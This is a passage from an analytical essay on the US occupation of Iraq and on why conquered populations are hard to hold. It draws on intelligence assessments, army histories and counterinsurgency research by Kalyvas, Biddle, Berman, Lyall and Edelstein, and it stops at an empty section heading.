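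The Kurdish north stayed mostly calm with very few coalition troops. It had a working government and its own armed forces, and neither order took these away. This suggests that the survival of local institutions mattered more than the number of coalition troops, but the comparison is rough because the Kurds had welcomed the invasion and would have been easier to govern in any case.

The Sunni areas would have been difficult for any occupier. Removing Saddam meant the Sunni minority would lose its privileged position, and if elections followed, the majority would rule it. Zakheim writes that some Sunni leaders even believed Sunnis were the majority, so an honest count was bound to look like fraud to them. Other Iraqis considered it a national or religious duty to fight foreign troops. Perry and colleagues think some armed resistance was probably inevitable, even with a larger force, an intact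 army and early elections.

Sunni resentment can explain why an insurgency started, but it doesn't explain why 29,000 civilians died in a year or why Iraqis of both communities came to depend on militias. They depended on militias largely because neither the coalition nor the government protected them. More troops might have reduced that dependence without doing much to settle who should rule Iraq. The two orders probably mattered less than the lack of security at first and more later, when the coalition wanted to hand over to an Iraqi army and had to build one from almost nothing.

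The Army's own history of the war combines these explanations. Rayburn and colleagues write that the deliberately small invasion force could defeat Iraq's decrepit army but could not fill the void when the state collapsed, and that Orders 1 and 2 made the situation far worse. Military Times' summary of the history, *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019), reports that commanders never had enough troops to defeat the Sunni insurgency and the Shia militias at the same time. Commanders also measured progress by money spent, Iraqis trained and insurgents killed, when they should have asked whether attacks were falling and local people were cooperating.

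*The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* concludes that the coalition needed more soldiers, a conclusion an army has an obvious interest in reaching. But the history also blames generals, who kept handing responsibility to Iraqi forces long after that policy had begun to fail. Its evidence is unusually extensive, drawing on nearly 30,000 pages of declassified documents and on interviews with President Bush and every commander of the war. Zakheim, who had reason to defend the Pentagon of those years, accepts most of the history's criticisms and confirms from his own experience that a very small group did the planning.

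The troop shortage was partly a choice. Rumsfeld wanted to bring forces home quickly, and the army's chief of staff decided to reorganise its brigades in the middle of the war. Sobchak recalls that in 2005, when there were three national votes to protect and Zarqawi's campaign was at its height, the army and marines "literally ran out of troops". During that year's elections, half the brigades in Iraq came from the National Guard, whose part-time soldiers had less experience. By the summer of 2006 Bush had lost faith in the strategy, and early in 2007 he sent about 30,000 more troops.

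Sobchak thinks haste did the most harm to the attempt to build an Iraqi army. American leaders always expected to leave within 18 to 24 months, so they kept choosing measures that would show results by then. He believes building a reliable army takes several decades, and he concedes that no American government could have kept control of Iraq for that long.

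## Was the failed occupation a failure of knowledge?

Before the invasion began, American analysts predicted much of what later went wrong in Iraq. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US spy agencies, finished two papers on what would follow Saddam's fall, one about Iraq and the other about the surrounding region. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, had requested them, and Paul Pillar, the council's officer for the Near East, wrote them, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NDN's *Intelligence reports predicted Iraq chaos*. The Senate Intelligence Committee made both papers public in *Prewar intelligence assessments about postwar Iraq* (2007).

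### The warnings

The National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) describes a deeply divided society. Sunni Arabs would face losing their privileged position, the Shia would want power to match their numbers, and victims of the old regime would take revenge on those who had served it. Pillar saw "a significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it. He expected Iraqis to care most about order, food and water at first, and then to ask when the foreigners would hand over power. He also thought the kind of authority Iraqis would accept most readily might not be the kind best able to run a war-damaged country.

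Some of this was directly relevant to later decisions. Pillar thought that the regular army, once purged of security officers, could keep order until Iraq had a new police force. He added that demobilising many soldiers would worsen unemployment in a country where up to half the labour force was already unemployed or underemployed.

In the regional paper, he expected al-Qaeda to exploit the transition with hit-and-run attacks on Americans. Common Dreams (2007) also reports his forecast that Iran's leaders might cooperate if they saw no threat to themselves, but would fear encirclement more the longer American forces stayed.

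In February 2003 the Army War College published *Reconstructing Iraq*, a study by its scholars Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill that the army staff had helped to set up. Terrill and Crane (2003) warned that military success would be "ephemeral" unless the United States was ready to spend considerable time, manpower and money on reconstruction. They listed 135 tasks needed to build and sustain a state, arranged them in four phases, and marked whether soldiers or civilians should do each one. They also advised against breaking up the Iraqi army, because it was one of the few institutions that united the country and its former soldiers might join militias.

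General Shinseki's warning was much shorter. On 25 February he gave the Senate his estimate of several hundred thousand troops, citing Iraq's size and ethnic tensions that could lead to other problems. Shinseki had commanded NATO's peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told a House committee that the estimate was far too high, partly because Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting each other as they had in Bosnia.

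Wolfowitz had some support for this. In early 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, noted that Iraq had little experience of communal strife, and Pillar wrote that Sunnis and Shia had mostly lived together in peace. But both also explained why that might change. The agency named Baghdad and the area around Kirkuk and Mosul as the most likely places for violence, and Pillar pointed out that Saddam's repression had helped keep the peace.

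The table compares forecasts in the council's two papers with later events.

| Forecast, January 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Iraqi groups might fight each other unless an occupier prevented it | Civil war by 2006 |
| Al-Qaeda would exploit the transition | Al-Qaeda in Iraq became one of the coalition's main enemies |
| Iran would try to shape the new Iraq | Iran backed Shia parties and militias |
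| A purged regular army could help to keep order | Never tried; most soldiers deserted and the coalition dissolved the army |
| Oil output could reach 3.1 million barrels a day within months if the oilfields survived | The oilfields mostly survived, but output stayed below 3 million until about 2012 |
| The war could create 1.45 million more refugees (a UN estimate) | Few Iraqis fled in 2003; about two million were abroad by 2007 |
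| A new government would have to account for Saddam's weapons of mass destruction | Iraq had no stockpiles |
| Some states would speed up their own weapons programmes | Libya gave up its programme in 2003; North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 |
| The worldwide terrorist threat would rise, then fall within three to five years | It had not fallen by 2007 |

The analysts did best on Iraqi politics, their main subject, and worst on weapons. But even some of their political forecasts were hopeful. Pillar thought the weakness of political Islam in Iraq favoured democracy, although he thought political Islam might grow if the economy recovered slowly and foreign troops stayed for long. Within two years, religious parties dominated Shia politics.

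### Who knew, and what they could have known

The Senate committee published an 81-page list of the papers' recipients. It included Stephen Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. Copies also went to the offices of Vice President Dick Cheney and Rumsfeld, and to committees of Congress. The list doesn't prove that anyone read the papers, but it makes it hard to argue that the warnings never reached the top of the government.

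The committee approved its report ten to five, with two Republicans joining the Democratic majority. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican, objected that the report picked out findings that seemed important in retrospect and so distorted what policymakers had received. Republicans also complained that the papers barely mentioned a Sunni insurgency and that the majority had voted to leave this out, according to a New York Times extract in Truthdig's *Senators Shame Bush Over Prewar Intelligence*.

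They were right about the paper on Iraq. Pillar mentions guerrilla war only in its last sentence, where he writes that "rogue" members of the old regime might join terrorist groups or fight on their own. Other analysts had been more direct. In *Intelligence Failure*, an article on the committee's 2008 report, Martin quotes estimates in which the Defense Intelligence Agency expected significant threats to American troops from Ba'athists, jihadists and Arab nationalists. The agency made these estimates at about the time Cheney was predicting joy in the streets of Baghdad and Basra.

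The day before the committee released its report, President Bush told reporters that he had received many warnings, "some of which happened, some of which didn't happen", and that he had weighed the risks against the rewards (The White House, *Press Conference by the President*, 2007). He had a fair point, because no government can prepare equally for every disaster on a long list. The administration did prepare for several. Its troops wore protective suits against chemical weapons, and Jay Garner's short-lived office spent much of its time planning for refugees, hunger and burning oil wells. None of these emergencies occurred on the expected scale. The administration prepared least for disorder and political violence, which the analysts had predicted most accurately.

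Bush and his advisers also couldn't tell in advance which analysts to believe. A later review published by the CIA found that the agencies' work on Iraqi weapons had been "wide of the mark" because it relied on untested assumptions and on information mostly gathered before late 1998. The reviewers found it ironic that policymakers had listened to the mistaken analysis of weapons and paid little attention to the accurate analysis of politics and culture. This difference is easier to explain by what the findings implied than by the agencies' reputation, because the weapons analysis supported an invasion and the political analysis made one look difficult.

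### Why the plan stayed the same

Perry and colleagues think the military did plan for the occupation, with several groups of planners working on it. The problem was that nobody determined what resources the change from fighting to governing would require or challenged the assumptions about what Iraq would look like.

Planners assumed that they would inherit a working government, that Iraqis would welcome the troops, and that the Iraqi army would still exist. Each assumption reduced the number of soldiers they thought they would need. General Tommy Franks, who ran Central Command, once mentioned that he expected to have 250,000 troops in Iraq after the main fighting, but that was the size of the force for defeating Saddam. He had not based it on the tasks of an occupation. Perry and colleagues found no serious discussion of how many troops those tasks would require.

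Planners made this worse by designing the battle first and leaving the aftermath for later. By the time anyone looked closely at the occupation, the only forces available for it were those the invasion plan provided. Perry and colleagues recommend starting from the intended political result, then working out what soldiers and civilians are needed to achieve it.

Rivalry between departments also weakened the warnings. Many officials in the Pentagon and in Cheney's office saw the State Department and the CIA as strongholds of opposition to the war, and the council had written its papers at the State Department's request. In January 2003 Bush gave the Pentagon responsibility for postwar Iraq. Rumsfeld then had Garner remove from his staff Thomas Warrick, who had run the State Department's own study of Iraq's future. But the army could have planned for looting without the State Department's permission,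 and Perry and colleagues caution that poor cooperation between departments doesn't explain why the army itself was unready for disorder in the first weeks.

Senator Dianne Feinstein went further than the committee majority. In comments quoted by The Nation, she wrote that decisions on troop numbers and on the purge of Ba'athists "flatly ignored" what intelligence officials had advised. Her claim is somewhat too strong for the council's papers, which contain no troop estimate. Pillar expressly made no projections about what an occupying force would do. He came closest in describing a July 2002 simulation in which Middle East experts played Iraqi factions, neighbouring states and foreign powers. The experts concluded that transforming Iraqi politics would require an "extremely large, long-term" American military presence. When the simulated United States committed only limited forces, Iraq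 ended up with a regime dominated by Sunni officers and a loose confederation of largely autonomous groups.

A planner could have used that finding to estimate how many troops the occupation needed, and checked the result against Shinseki's estimate. In February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion, that would have meant telling the president that the invasion force was too small to hold the country.

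### A second attempt with better methods

By 2007 the Americans had four years of experience in Iraq and a new counterinsurgency manual. Published in December 2006, the manual told soldiers to protect the population first and to live among it. Its lead author was Conrad Crane. General David Petraeus, who had overseen the manual, took command in Baghdad in February 2007.

Bush sent five more brigades, the last due in Baghdad by mid-June. He told reporters in May that their task was to secure the capital so that Iraqi politicians could work on reconciliation. He said he expected more American and Iraqi casualties as the troops moved into new areas. American soldiers left their large bases for small posts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods and put up concrete walls between Sunni and Shia districts. About 900 Americans died in 2007, more than in any other year of the war.

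Meanwhile many Sunnis had changed sides. In September 2006 tribal leaders around Ramadi, the capital of the western province of Anbar, formed an alliance against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had murdered sheikhs and taken over their smuggling business. The movement became known as the Awakening. American commanders began to pay its fighters, many of them former insurgents, and signed similar agreements with Sunni groups elsewhere. These local units, the Sons of Iraq, eventually had around 100,000 members, who typically earned about $300 a month. They made insurgents easier to identify because men who had recently fought beside al-Qaeda knew its members by name.

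In August 2007 Muqtada al-Sadr also ordered his Shia militia to cease fire. Violence then fell steeply. Iraq Body Count recorded about 26,000 civilian deaths in 2007, about 10,000 in 2008 and about 5,000 in 2009.

### Testing the surge

Americans called the troop increase "the surge", and many credited it with stopping the killing. Others credited the Awakening, or the fact that Sunnis and Shia no longer lived in the same neighbourhoods. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Jeffrey Friedman, Jacob Shapiro and Stephen Biddle, who had led the study of the invasion, compared these explanations.

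They used declassified military records of more than 193,000 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008. They also interviewed 70 officers who had served in Iraq during that period, and used the interviews to date when Sons of Iraq units formed in 38 local areas. They could then compare how quickly violence was changing in each area before and after the local Sunnis changed sides.

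Extra troops and better methods do not seem to have been enough by themselves. In nearly two-thirds of the areas, violence fell faster after the Sunni units formed. Before that, it had been falling too slowly to calm the country by the summer of 2008, when the additional brigades went home.

The Awakening does not seem to have been enough by itself either. Sunni tribes tried to break with al-Qaeda several times between 2004 and 2006, but al-Qaeda crushed these attempts by killing the leaders, whom the Americans had too few troops to protect. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro also doubted that separating Sunnis and Shia had ended the violence. Militias that had cleared a mixed district in Baghdad often moved on to attack the next one, and some of the worst violence occurred in areas that had never been mixed. The three researchers concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both needed to reduce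 the violence, and that neither would have been enough without the other.

Critics responded in the same journal in 2013. John Hagan, Joshua Kaiser and Anna Hanson argued that the article underrated sectarian cleansing. *Baghdad Nights* (2008), an analysis of satellite images by John Agnew and colleagues, gives them some support. It showed that many Sunni neighbourhoods had darkened at night before the surge could have had much effect, presumably because their residents had fled or died. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long put more weight on the tribes' own decisions, and the timing in Anbar supports their view, since the Awakening began there months before the first additional brigade arrived. Gian Gentile, who had commanded a battalion in Baghdad in 2006, denied that the methods were new, saying that his soldiers had already been doing much of what the manual recommended.

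The data can't settle all of this. Coalition soldiers compiled the incident records, so the records probably cover attacks on coalition troops more completely than murders of civilians at night. The officers interviewed had reason to think well of their own work. Sons of Iraq units did not form at random and may have appeared where al-Qaeda was already losing. Most importantly for the question of knowledge, the additional brigades and the new methods arrived together, and *Testing the Surge* treats them as a single policy, so it can't show how much the methods would have achieved without more soldiers.

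Still, the comparison with the failed tribal revolts is persuasive. The Americans had offers of collaboration before 2007 and wasted them, because they lacked troops near the tribes and often did not see what the offers were worth. Better judgment helped them use the opportunity when it came again, but they did not create it. The article concludes that the same methods can't be expected to work in a country without something like the Awakening.

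### From the agreement to Mosul

Lower violence was supposed to give Iraq's politicians time to reach a settlement. In May 2007 Bush told a reporter that American troops would leave if the Iraqi government asked them to. In November 2008 his administration signed an agreement to withdraw them all by the end of 2011.

The Iraqi prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, led a Shia party and had little reason to trust the Sons of Iraq, 100,000 armed Sunnis, many of whom had fought his government. He promised them jobs, but fewer than half received one. In the election of March 2010, a rival coalition with strong Sunni support won two more seats than Maliki's. He kept his office after months of bargaining, and the United States acquiesced.

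In 2011 the American and Iraqi governments discussed keeping a few thousand American troops in Iraq. The talks failed, mainly because Washington wanted the Iraqi parliament to protect those troops from prosecution and Iraqi leaders would not ask it to. The last convoy crossed into Kuwait on 18 December. The next day Maliki's government announced an arrest warrant for Vice President Tariq al-Hashimi, one of the most senior Sunnis in the country.

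Sunni protests followed, and government forces killed dozens of people when they raided a protest camp at Hawija in April 2013. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had survived in the north and grown stronger in the Syrian civil war, now called itself the Islamic State. Its fighters took Fallujah in January 2014. In June perhaps 1,500 of them attacked Mosul, the largest city in the north, and the much larger garrison fled within days.

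The United States had spent more than $20 billion on Iraq's new security forces, but the army that fled Mosul had some of the same faults as Saddam's. Maliki had given commands to loyalists, many units existed largely on paper because officers pocketed the pay of absent soldiers, and few of the soldiers present were willing to die for the government. In August American aircraft were again bombing targets in Iraq.

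People who blame the withdrawal argue, plausibly, that even a small American force would have restrained Maliki and noticed the army's decay. But nearly 50,000 American troops were still in Iraq when he outmanoeuvred his rivals in 2010, and a tenth as many probably could not have made him share power.

### Three diagnoses

The occupiers lacked knowledge that would have helped them, but ignorance can't explain the decisions to send a small force and dissolve the army, since officials had written advice against both. The occupiers plainly knew too little about Iraq's weapons, which were the main public reason for the war, and about the Iraqi state. The United States had had no embassy in Baghdad since 1991, and even Pillar assumed that local police and surviving civil servants would be there to help, not foreseeing that nearly all of them would go home. Later, American commanders failed to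 recognise a civil war as it was happening, and they often did not know who in a given street was planting the bombs.

Those decisions are the best evidence for a second diagnosis, that the knowledge existed and the people in charge did not use it. Terrill and Crane had published their advice about the army three months before Order 2. Shinseki gave his estimate in public. A cleverer adviser, human or machine, would have had to persuade the same few officials, who had already rejected good advice because it conflicted with a war they had decided to fight. This diagnosis fits the spring of 2003 well, but it is easy to overstate. The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time, when they were mixed in with all the others, and following them would have improved the occupation but might not have saved it.

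Events after 2007 favour the most pessimistic diagnosis, that no amount of knowledge would have been enough. By 2008 the Americans had experienced commanders, good local information and a sound manual, and violence had fallen by more than half. They still could not bring about a political settlement, because Maliki understood his own interests and had reasons to keep Sunnis weak. Pillar had written in 2003 that political transformation was the task "least susceptible to outside intervention and management". Even so, failure may not have been inevitable. Some American officials in Baghdad argued in 2010 that Washington should back Maliki's rivals, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had done so.

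How useful knowledge could have been also depends on the aim. Building a stable democracy in Iraq would have been hard however accurate the forecasts were. But a government that believed its own analysts could have chosen a larger force, a less ambitious aim such as replacing Saddam with another strongman, or no invasion.

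## Why is a population harder to hold than an army is to defeat?

An army can surrender as a body because a few people at the top can decide for everyone below them, and soldiers are used to following orders. After General Alfred Jodl signed Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945, millions of soldiers stopped fighting within days, and Iraq's army later stopped fighting without a signed surrender.

A population is hard to hold because each person in an occupied country decides whether to pay the tax, stop at the checkpoint or report a neighbour, and can decide differently the next day. Resistance can also continue with a much smaller share of the people than an army needs to keep fighting. An army has lost when nine in ten of its soldiers have given up, but if 99.9 per cent of Iraq's 25 million people had obeyed the coalition, the other 25,000 could still have fought a serious insurgency.

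But people who decide separately are also easy to punish one at a time, which is why an unpopular dictator can rule for decades. Saddam was president of Iraq for 24 years. A conquered population becomes hard to hold when an armed organisation hides in it and can punish anyone who helps the new ruler.

### Finding the enemy

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, calls the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians the identification problem. He quotes an American officer in an Afghan village who reckoned that two in ten of the people there wanted to kill him, and that he had to work out which two. Kalyvas says the problem arises because fighters can pass for farmers whenever it suits them, and because the neighbours who know who they are usually keep quiet, some from sympathy and some from fear.

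Against insurgents, most of an army's strength goes to waste. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service disclosed that it was spending 44 per cent of its budget against the Irish Republican Army, which had about 600 fighters.

Insurgents have a similar problem because they can't be sure which neighbours or comrades are informers. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action. The side that civilians talk to therefore has a large advantage.

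### Control before loyalty

Kalyvas thinks that civilians often start to help an armed group after it gains control of a place, meaning its men can move there safely by day and night and can keep the other side out. The group can then protect people who help it and punish those who help its enemies. The popular view has the order reversed: civilians talk to the side they like, so an occupier should win their "hearts and minds" with fair government, schools and clean water. Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other and that no ruler can rely on fear alone for long, but he argues that during a war, control may outweigh people's earlier preferences.

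The governments of Mozambique and Tanzania both moved peasants into new villages, and peasants in the two countries disliked the villages about equally. Thousands of Mozambicans joined RENAMO, a rebel army that South Africa financed, but only after the rebels had shut government troops out of their area. In Tanzania, where no rebel army challenged the state, peasants did not revolt. In occupied France, young men avoiding forced labour in Germany were more likely to join the Milice, a pro-German militia, if they lived in a city, and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. A historian who used court records estimated that about 5 per cent of Milice recruits joined from conviction.

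This makes it very hard to tell what people under occupation actually want. A Vietnamese rice farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local communists would report that 90 per cent of the village supported the revolution, while the village chief would report a 95 per cent turnout and near-unanimous support for anti-communist candidates.

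Kalyvas tested his theory systematically only on the Greek civil war of the 1940s, and many of his other cases are anecdotal. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews later tests. One used American military ratings of who controlled each hamlet in Vietnam. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents, killed selected individuals mostly in hamlets they largely but not completely controlled. The theory predicts this pattern because insurgents with complete control have few enemies left to kill, and civilians are too frightened to give either side names where control is evenly split.

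Other tests found an important exception. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively in neighbourhoods that guerrillas nearly controlled, using information mainly from guerrilla defectors. Israel did much the same in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. A side with overwhelming resources can apparently get names by interrogation, threats or bribery in places it doesn't hold. Facial recognition software may give it another way, but the other villagers still have to live with whichever side is there at night.

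### The informant's choice

Suppose a baker knows which house hides a bomb-maker. Let *b* be what he gains by telling the occupier, *q* the chance that the insurgents find out and punish him, and *h* the harm they would do. He informs if the benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*b* > *q* × *h*

If *b* is 5 and *h* is 100, in arbitrary units, he informs only when *q* is below 5 per cent.

Suppose that the real risk is 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 20. If the occupier opens a clinic and explains its good intentions, and this doubles the benefit to 10, the baker still says nothing. If the occupier instead puts a patrol base at the end of his street and sets up an anonymous telephone line, and the risk drops to 3 per cent, the expected harm falls to 3. He then makes the call for the original benefit of 5, even if his opinion of the occupier has not changed.

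In the formula, doubling the benefit has the same effect as halving the risk, but protection matters more because an occupier can reduce the risk by a much larger factor than it can raise the benefit. Hardly anything it can offer the baker compares with the murder of his family. He will enjoy a safer street or a new clinic even if somebody else makes the call, and although cash would go to him alone, the neighbours may notice that he has it. Protection can cut the risk from 20 per cent to almost nothing.

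This rule simplifies a richer model. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, describe a contest among a government, a rebel group and a community. The government chooses how much to spend on services and on fighting, and the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. The community sees both and decides whether to share what it knows. If it shares nothing, the government can't control the area however hard it fights. The community shares information when

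*n* < *g* + *v*

where *n* is its attachment to rebel rule, *g* is the value of the services it gets only under government control, and *v* is the harm it suffers from rebel attacks when the rebels are in charge. One consequence is that rebels have to restrain themselves, because too many bombs can turn even sympathisers into informants.

Berman and colleagues first assume that informants are anonymous, so nobody risks punishment. In an extension, rebels can retaliate against the whole community (*r*) and provide their own services (*s*), and the condition becomes *n* < *g* + *v* − *r* − *s*. Each unit of retaliation then cancels a unit of government services.

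Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq with military records of about 169,000 attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces between 2004 and 2008, and with data on reconstruction spending in the country's 104 districts. They concentrated on roughly $3 billion that went mostly to fairly small local projects chosen by American commanders. When they compared changes within the same district from one half-year to the next, more spending went with fewer attacks. Districts that received more money than others had more attacks, but commanders were sending it to places where they expected violence.

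That effect appeared only from 2007, when each extra dollar per resident was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months. The average for the whole period was about 59 attacks. Projects of up to $50,000 reduced violence at least five times as much per dollar as larger ones. The other nine-tenths of the reconstruction money had no detectable benefit.

Berman and colleagues think spending began to work in 2007 because soldiers had moved into the neighbourhoods and learned what people needed. Going by the baker's calculation, the soldiers may also have made it safer to talk. The data can't separate these explanations, and they record attacks, not tips, so the role of information is an inference. More troops alone probably don't explain the result, since it was much the same when the researchers left out Baghdad, where reinforcements were concentrated. The researchers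 also found more attacks where unemployment was lower, which doesn't fit the theory that men join insurgencies because they lack work. The benefits of spending may not carry over to other wars. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, a study of Afghanistan, judged reconstruction there ineffective.

### Fewer soldiers on foot

States used to beat insurgents much more often. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which guerrillas fought a state and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. For other states the rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. A win meant that the state destroyed the insurgents or ended the war without political concessions, and a compromise counted as a failure. Many occupations never face an insurgency, so these are not success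 rates for occupations.

Lyall and Wilson argue that armies stopped learning about civilians. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole most of their food where they fought. They were often brutal, but they had to know the local languages, quarrels and powerful families. From 1917, armies put more soldiers into vehicles and brought fuel and spare parts from home. They had fewer infantry, lived on large bases and met fewer civilians.

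Railways provide a small test of this. In 22 wars before 1918, armies that used trains to supplement what they took locally did somewhat worse than armies without trains. Among armies after 1918, going from the least mechanised quarter to the most mechanised cut the estimated chance of victory by half, with a very wide margin of error, from 7 to 89 per cent.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04.

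| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (including attached units) |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks per day | 5 | the most of any army division (average about 25) |
| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

The 101st set up an anonymous tip line and handed out its number on patrol. Weekly tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 in January 2004. The 4th Infantry Division arrested far more people but often couldn't tell who mattered, and an army inspector concluded that it was rounding up whole villages. The town of Sharqat lay across the boundary between the two divisions, and its mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over both halves.

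The comparison makes the 101st look somewhat better than it should. The other division had to deal with Tikrit, Saddam's home town, while the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had welcomed the invasion. Wilson had also been the 101st's chief of plans. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive, not definitive. Its most uncomfortable finding is probably the one in the last row of the table, that soldiers on foot learned more but were easier to kill. A government that wants low casualties will tend to keep its troops in armoured vehicles, where they learn less.

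Later work found a smaller decline. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, looked only at foreign powers fighting insurgents and found that they succeeded in 72 per cent of cases before 1946 and 48 per cent afterwards. Some of the difference from earlier findings arises because they counted military success, and an army can defeat guerrillas even if its government later grants their demands.

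The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Nationalism, mass literacy and hostility to colonial rule all spread in the same century as tanks. Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones in the same decade, which is good evidence that the date alone doesn't explain the decline. But they counted the vehicles in a state's whole arsenal in the year before the war, not the ones it sent to fight. Nineteenth-century armies also had advantages other than local knowledge. Britain won the Boer War of 1899–1902, one of the victories in the data, partly by burning farms and confining civilians in camps where tens of thousands died.

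### Stakes, time and foreign rule

American officers in Iraq noticed that people gave them less information near the end of a unit's tour. Iraqis knew that the soldiers who had protected them were about to leave, and they did not yet trust the replacements. The baker has the same worry about the foreigners leaving for good. His risk may be 2 per cent while the battalion is there, but if he expects it to rise to 30 per cent after they go home, he will keep quiet now.

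An occupier can't easily reassure residents that it will keep protecting them. It intends to leave, and even if its commander sincerely promises to stay until the town is safe, voters or a new government at home can overrule him. Events in Mosul, where the 101st Airborne Division had its headquarters, showed that residents had reason to be cautious. A much smaller force replaced the division early in 2004, and that November insurgents overran the city's police stations and most of the police deserted. Promising to stay for good would anger everyone who wants the foreigners out. Insurgents don't need to promise anything, because people assume the insurgents will still be living there after the occupier leaves.

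The two sides also have different amounts to lose. The political scientist Andrew Mack made this the central point of *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), written as the Vietnam War was ending. The insurgents could not invade the United States, so for Americans the war was one concern among many, and they argued about whether it was worth the money and the lives, while the insurgents put it before everything else. Mack concluded that the weaker side can win the war without winning battles if it avoids destruction and keeps imposing losses until people in the stronger country decide to stop.

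Iraqi soldiers who would not die for Saddam in April 2003 had little to gain from his survival. A few months later, some of them were fighting for their own towns, incomes and standing.

*Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compared democracies with other states and found no link between democracy and defeat. Lyall points out that most earlier research had looked only at democracies. His finding weakens the claim, which Mack's argument might suggest, that democracies are especially bad at these wars because their voters can demand a withdrawal. It does less to weaken Mack's claim about stakes, because dictatorships can also tire of distant wars. In 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew their own authoritarian government, largely because they were weary of fighting in Africa.

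Many people also object to foreign rule as such. In Lyall and Wilson's data, being a foreign occupier cut a state's estimated chance of victory by 59 per cent after 1918 but made no clear difference before. That fits the spread of nationalism, but part of the effect may arise because foreign armies tend not to speak the local language and everyone expects them to leave. The effect is also no longer statistically clear in models that allow for some countries being unusually good or bad at these wars.

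### Coercion and deals

So far, it seems that an occupier does best by protecting civilians, learning about them and providing useful services. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton disputes much of this in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021). She studied campaigns that advocates of good governance often cite as models, including those in Malaya, the Dhofar region of Oman, and El Salvador, and found that the governments made few of the reforms they are famous for, or made them after the insurgency had begun to weaken.

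In Hazelton's account, governments won by making deals with elites, using force to cut insurgents off from civilians, and attacking the insurgents directly. A warlord, tribal leader or rival politician who changes sides brings fighters and local knowledge, and he usually wants money or power for himself rather than better government for everyone. Broad reforms can even hurt the government's effort by threatening the powerful people it depends on. In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food. Hungry guerrillas could no longer get supplies from the villagers, so the British largely avoided having to win people over one by one.

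The argument fits some of what happened in Iraq, where the Awakening was a deal with Sunni leaders and concrete walls restricted movement in Baghdad. Kalyvas also gives coercion a large role, since people in his account often help the side they fear. But he distinguishes punishing people for what they have done from punishing everyone in a place. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004), he argues that indiscriminate punishment backfires under conditions that are quite common. If soldiers burn the houses of the innocent along with those of the guilty, people can no longer protect themselves by staying out of the insurgency and may be safer joining it.

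Hazelton studied only campaigns that governments won, so the cases can't show how often the same methods fail. The Soviet Union used enormous force in Afghanistan in the 1980s, made deals with local commanders, and still withdrew without defeating the rebels. It is also debatable whether the government won in El Salvador, where the war ended in 1992 with an agreement that let the rebels become a political party, an outcome Lyall and Wilson would count as a draw.

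The case that reform is unnecessary is therefore stronger than the case for brutality. Governments have beaten insurgents without governing well, but they needed local partners and some way to separate fighters from everyone else. Local partners are especially difficult for a foreign occupier to secure. In Oman and El Salvador, the government was the country's own and was going to stay, so a local leader who made a deal with it could expect to benefit for years. The Sunni fighters who changed sides in Iraq made their deal with the Americans, but within a few years they depended on Maliki to honour it.

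## How often have conquerors kept control, and by what means?

Foreign occupiers have failed more often than they have succeeded, but many of those that failed held their territory for decades. Edelstein studied 24 occupations and judged seven mainly successful, four mixed and 13 mainly failures. Six of the seven successes began as the Second World War was ending, and the other was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. He later extended the study to 26 cases and kept its central argument, that an occupation needs a long and expensive commitment to succeed but a long stay provokes nationalist resistance.

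Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, used the occupation to protect the Suez Canal, and did not fully leave until 1954. Edelstein counts this as a failure because the occupation cost far more than Britain had planned and turned Egyptians against it. He says the same of the American occupation of the Philippines, although the United States defeated an insurgency there and stayed until 1945. Nine of his 13 failures lasted at least ten years. His results therefore show how seldom occupations were worthwhile, and strong states that only wanted to keep control succeeded more often than his rate of seven successes in 24 occupations.

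His definitions also leave out many of the conquerors who did best, including Germany in wartime France and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe after 1945. The data exclude cases in which a ruler found a conquered province so easy to hold that he decided to keep it.

Edelstein found that nine of 17 ambitious occupations, which set out to remake a country, succeeded at least partly, compared with two of seven limited ones. But eight of the ambitious occupations began between 1943 and 1945. Only two of the other nine succeeded even partly, so the difference may be due to the circumstances of the 1940s rather than to ambition.

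### Edelstein's three conditions

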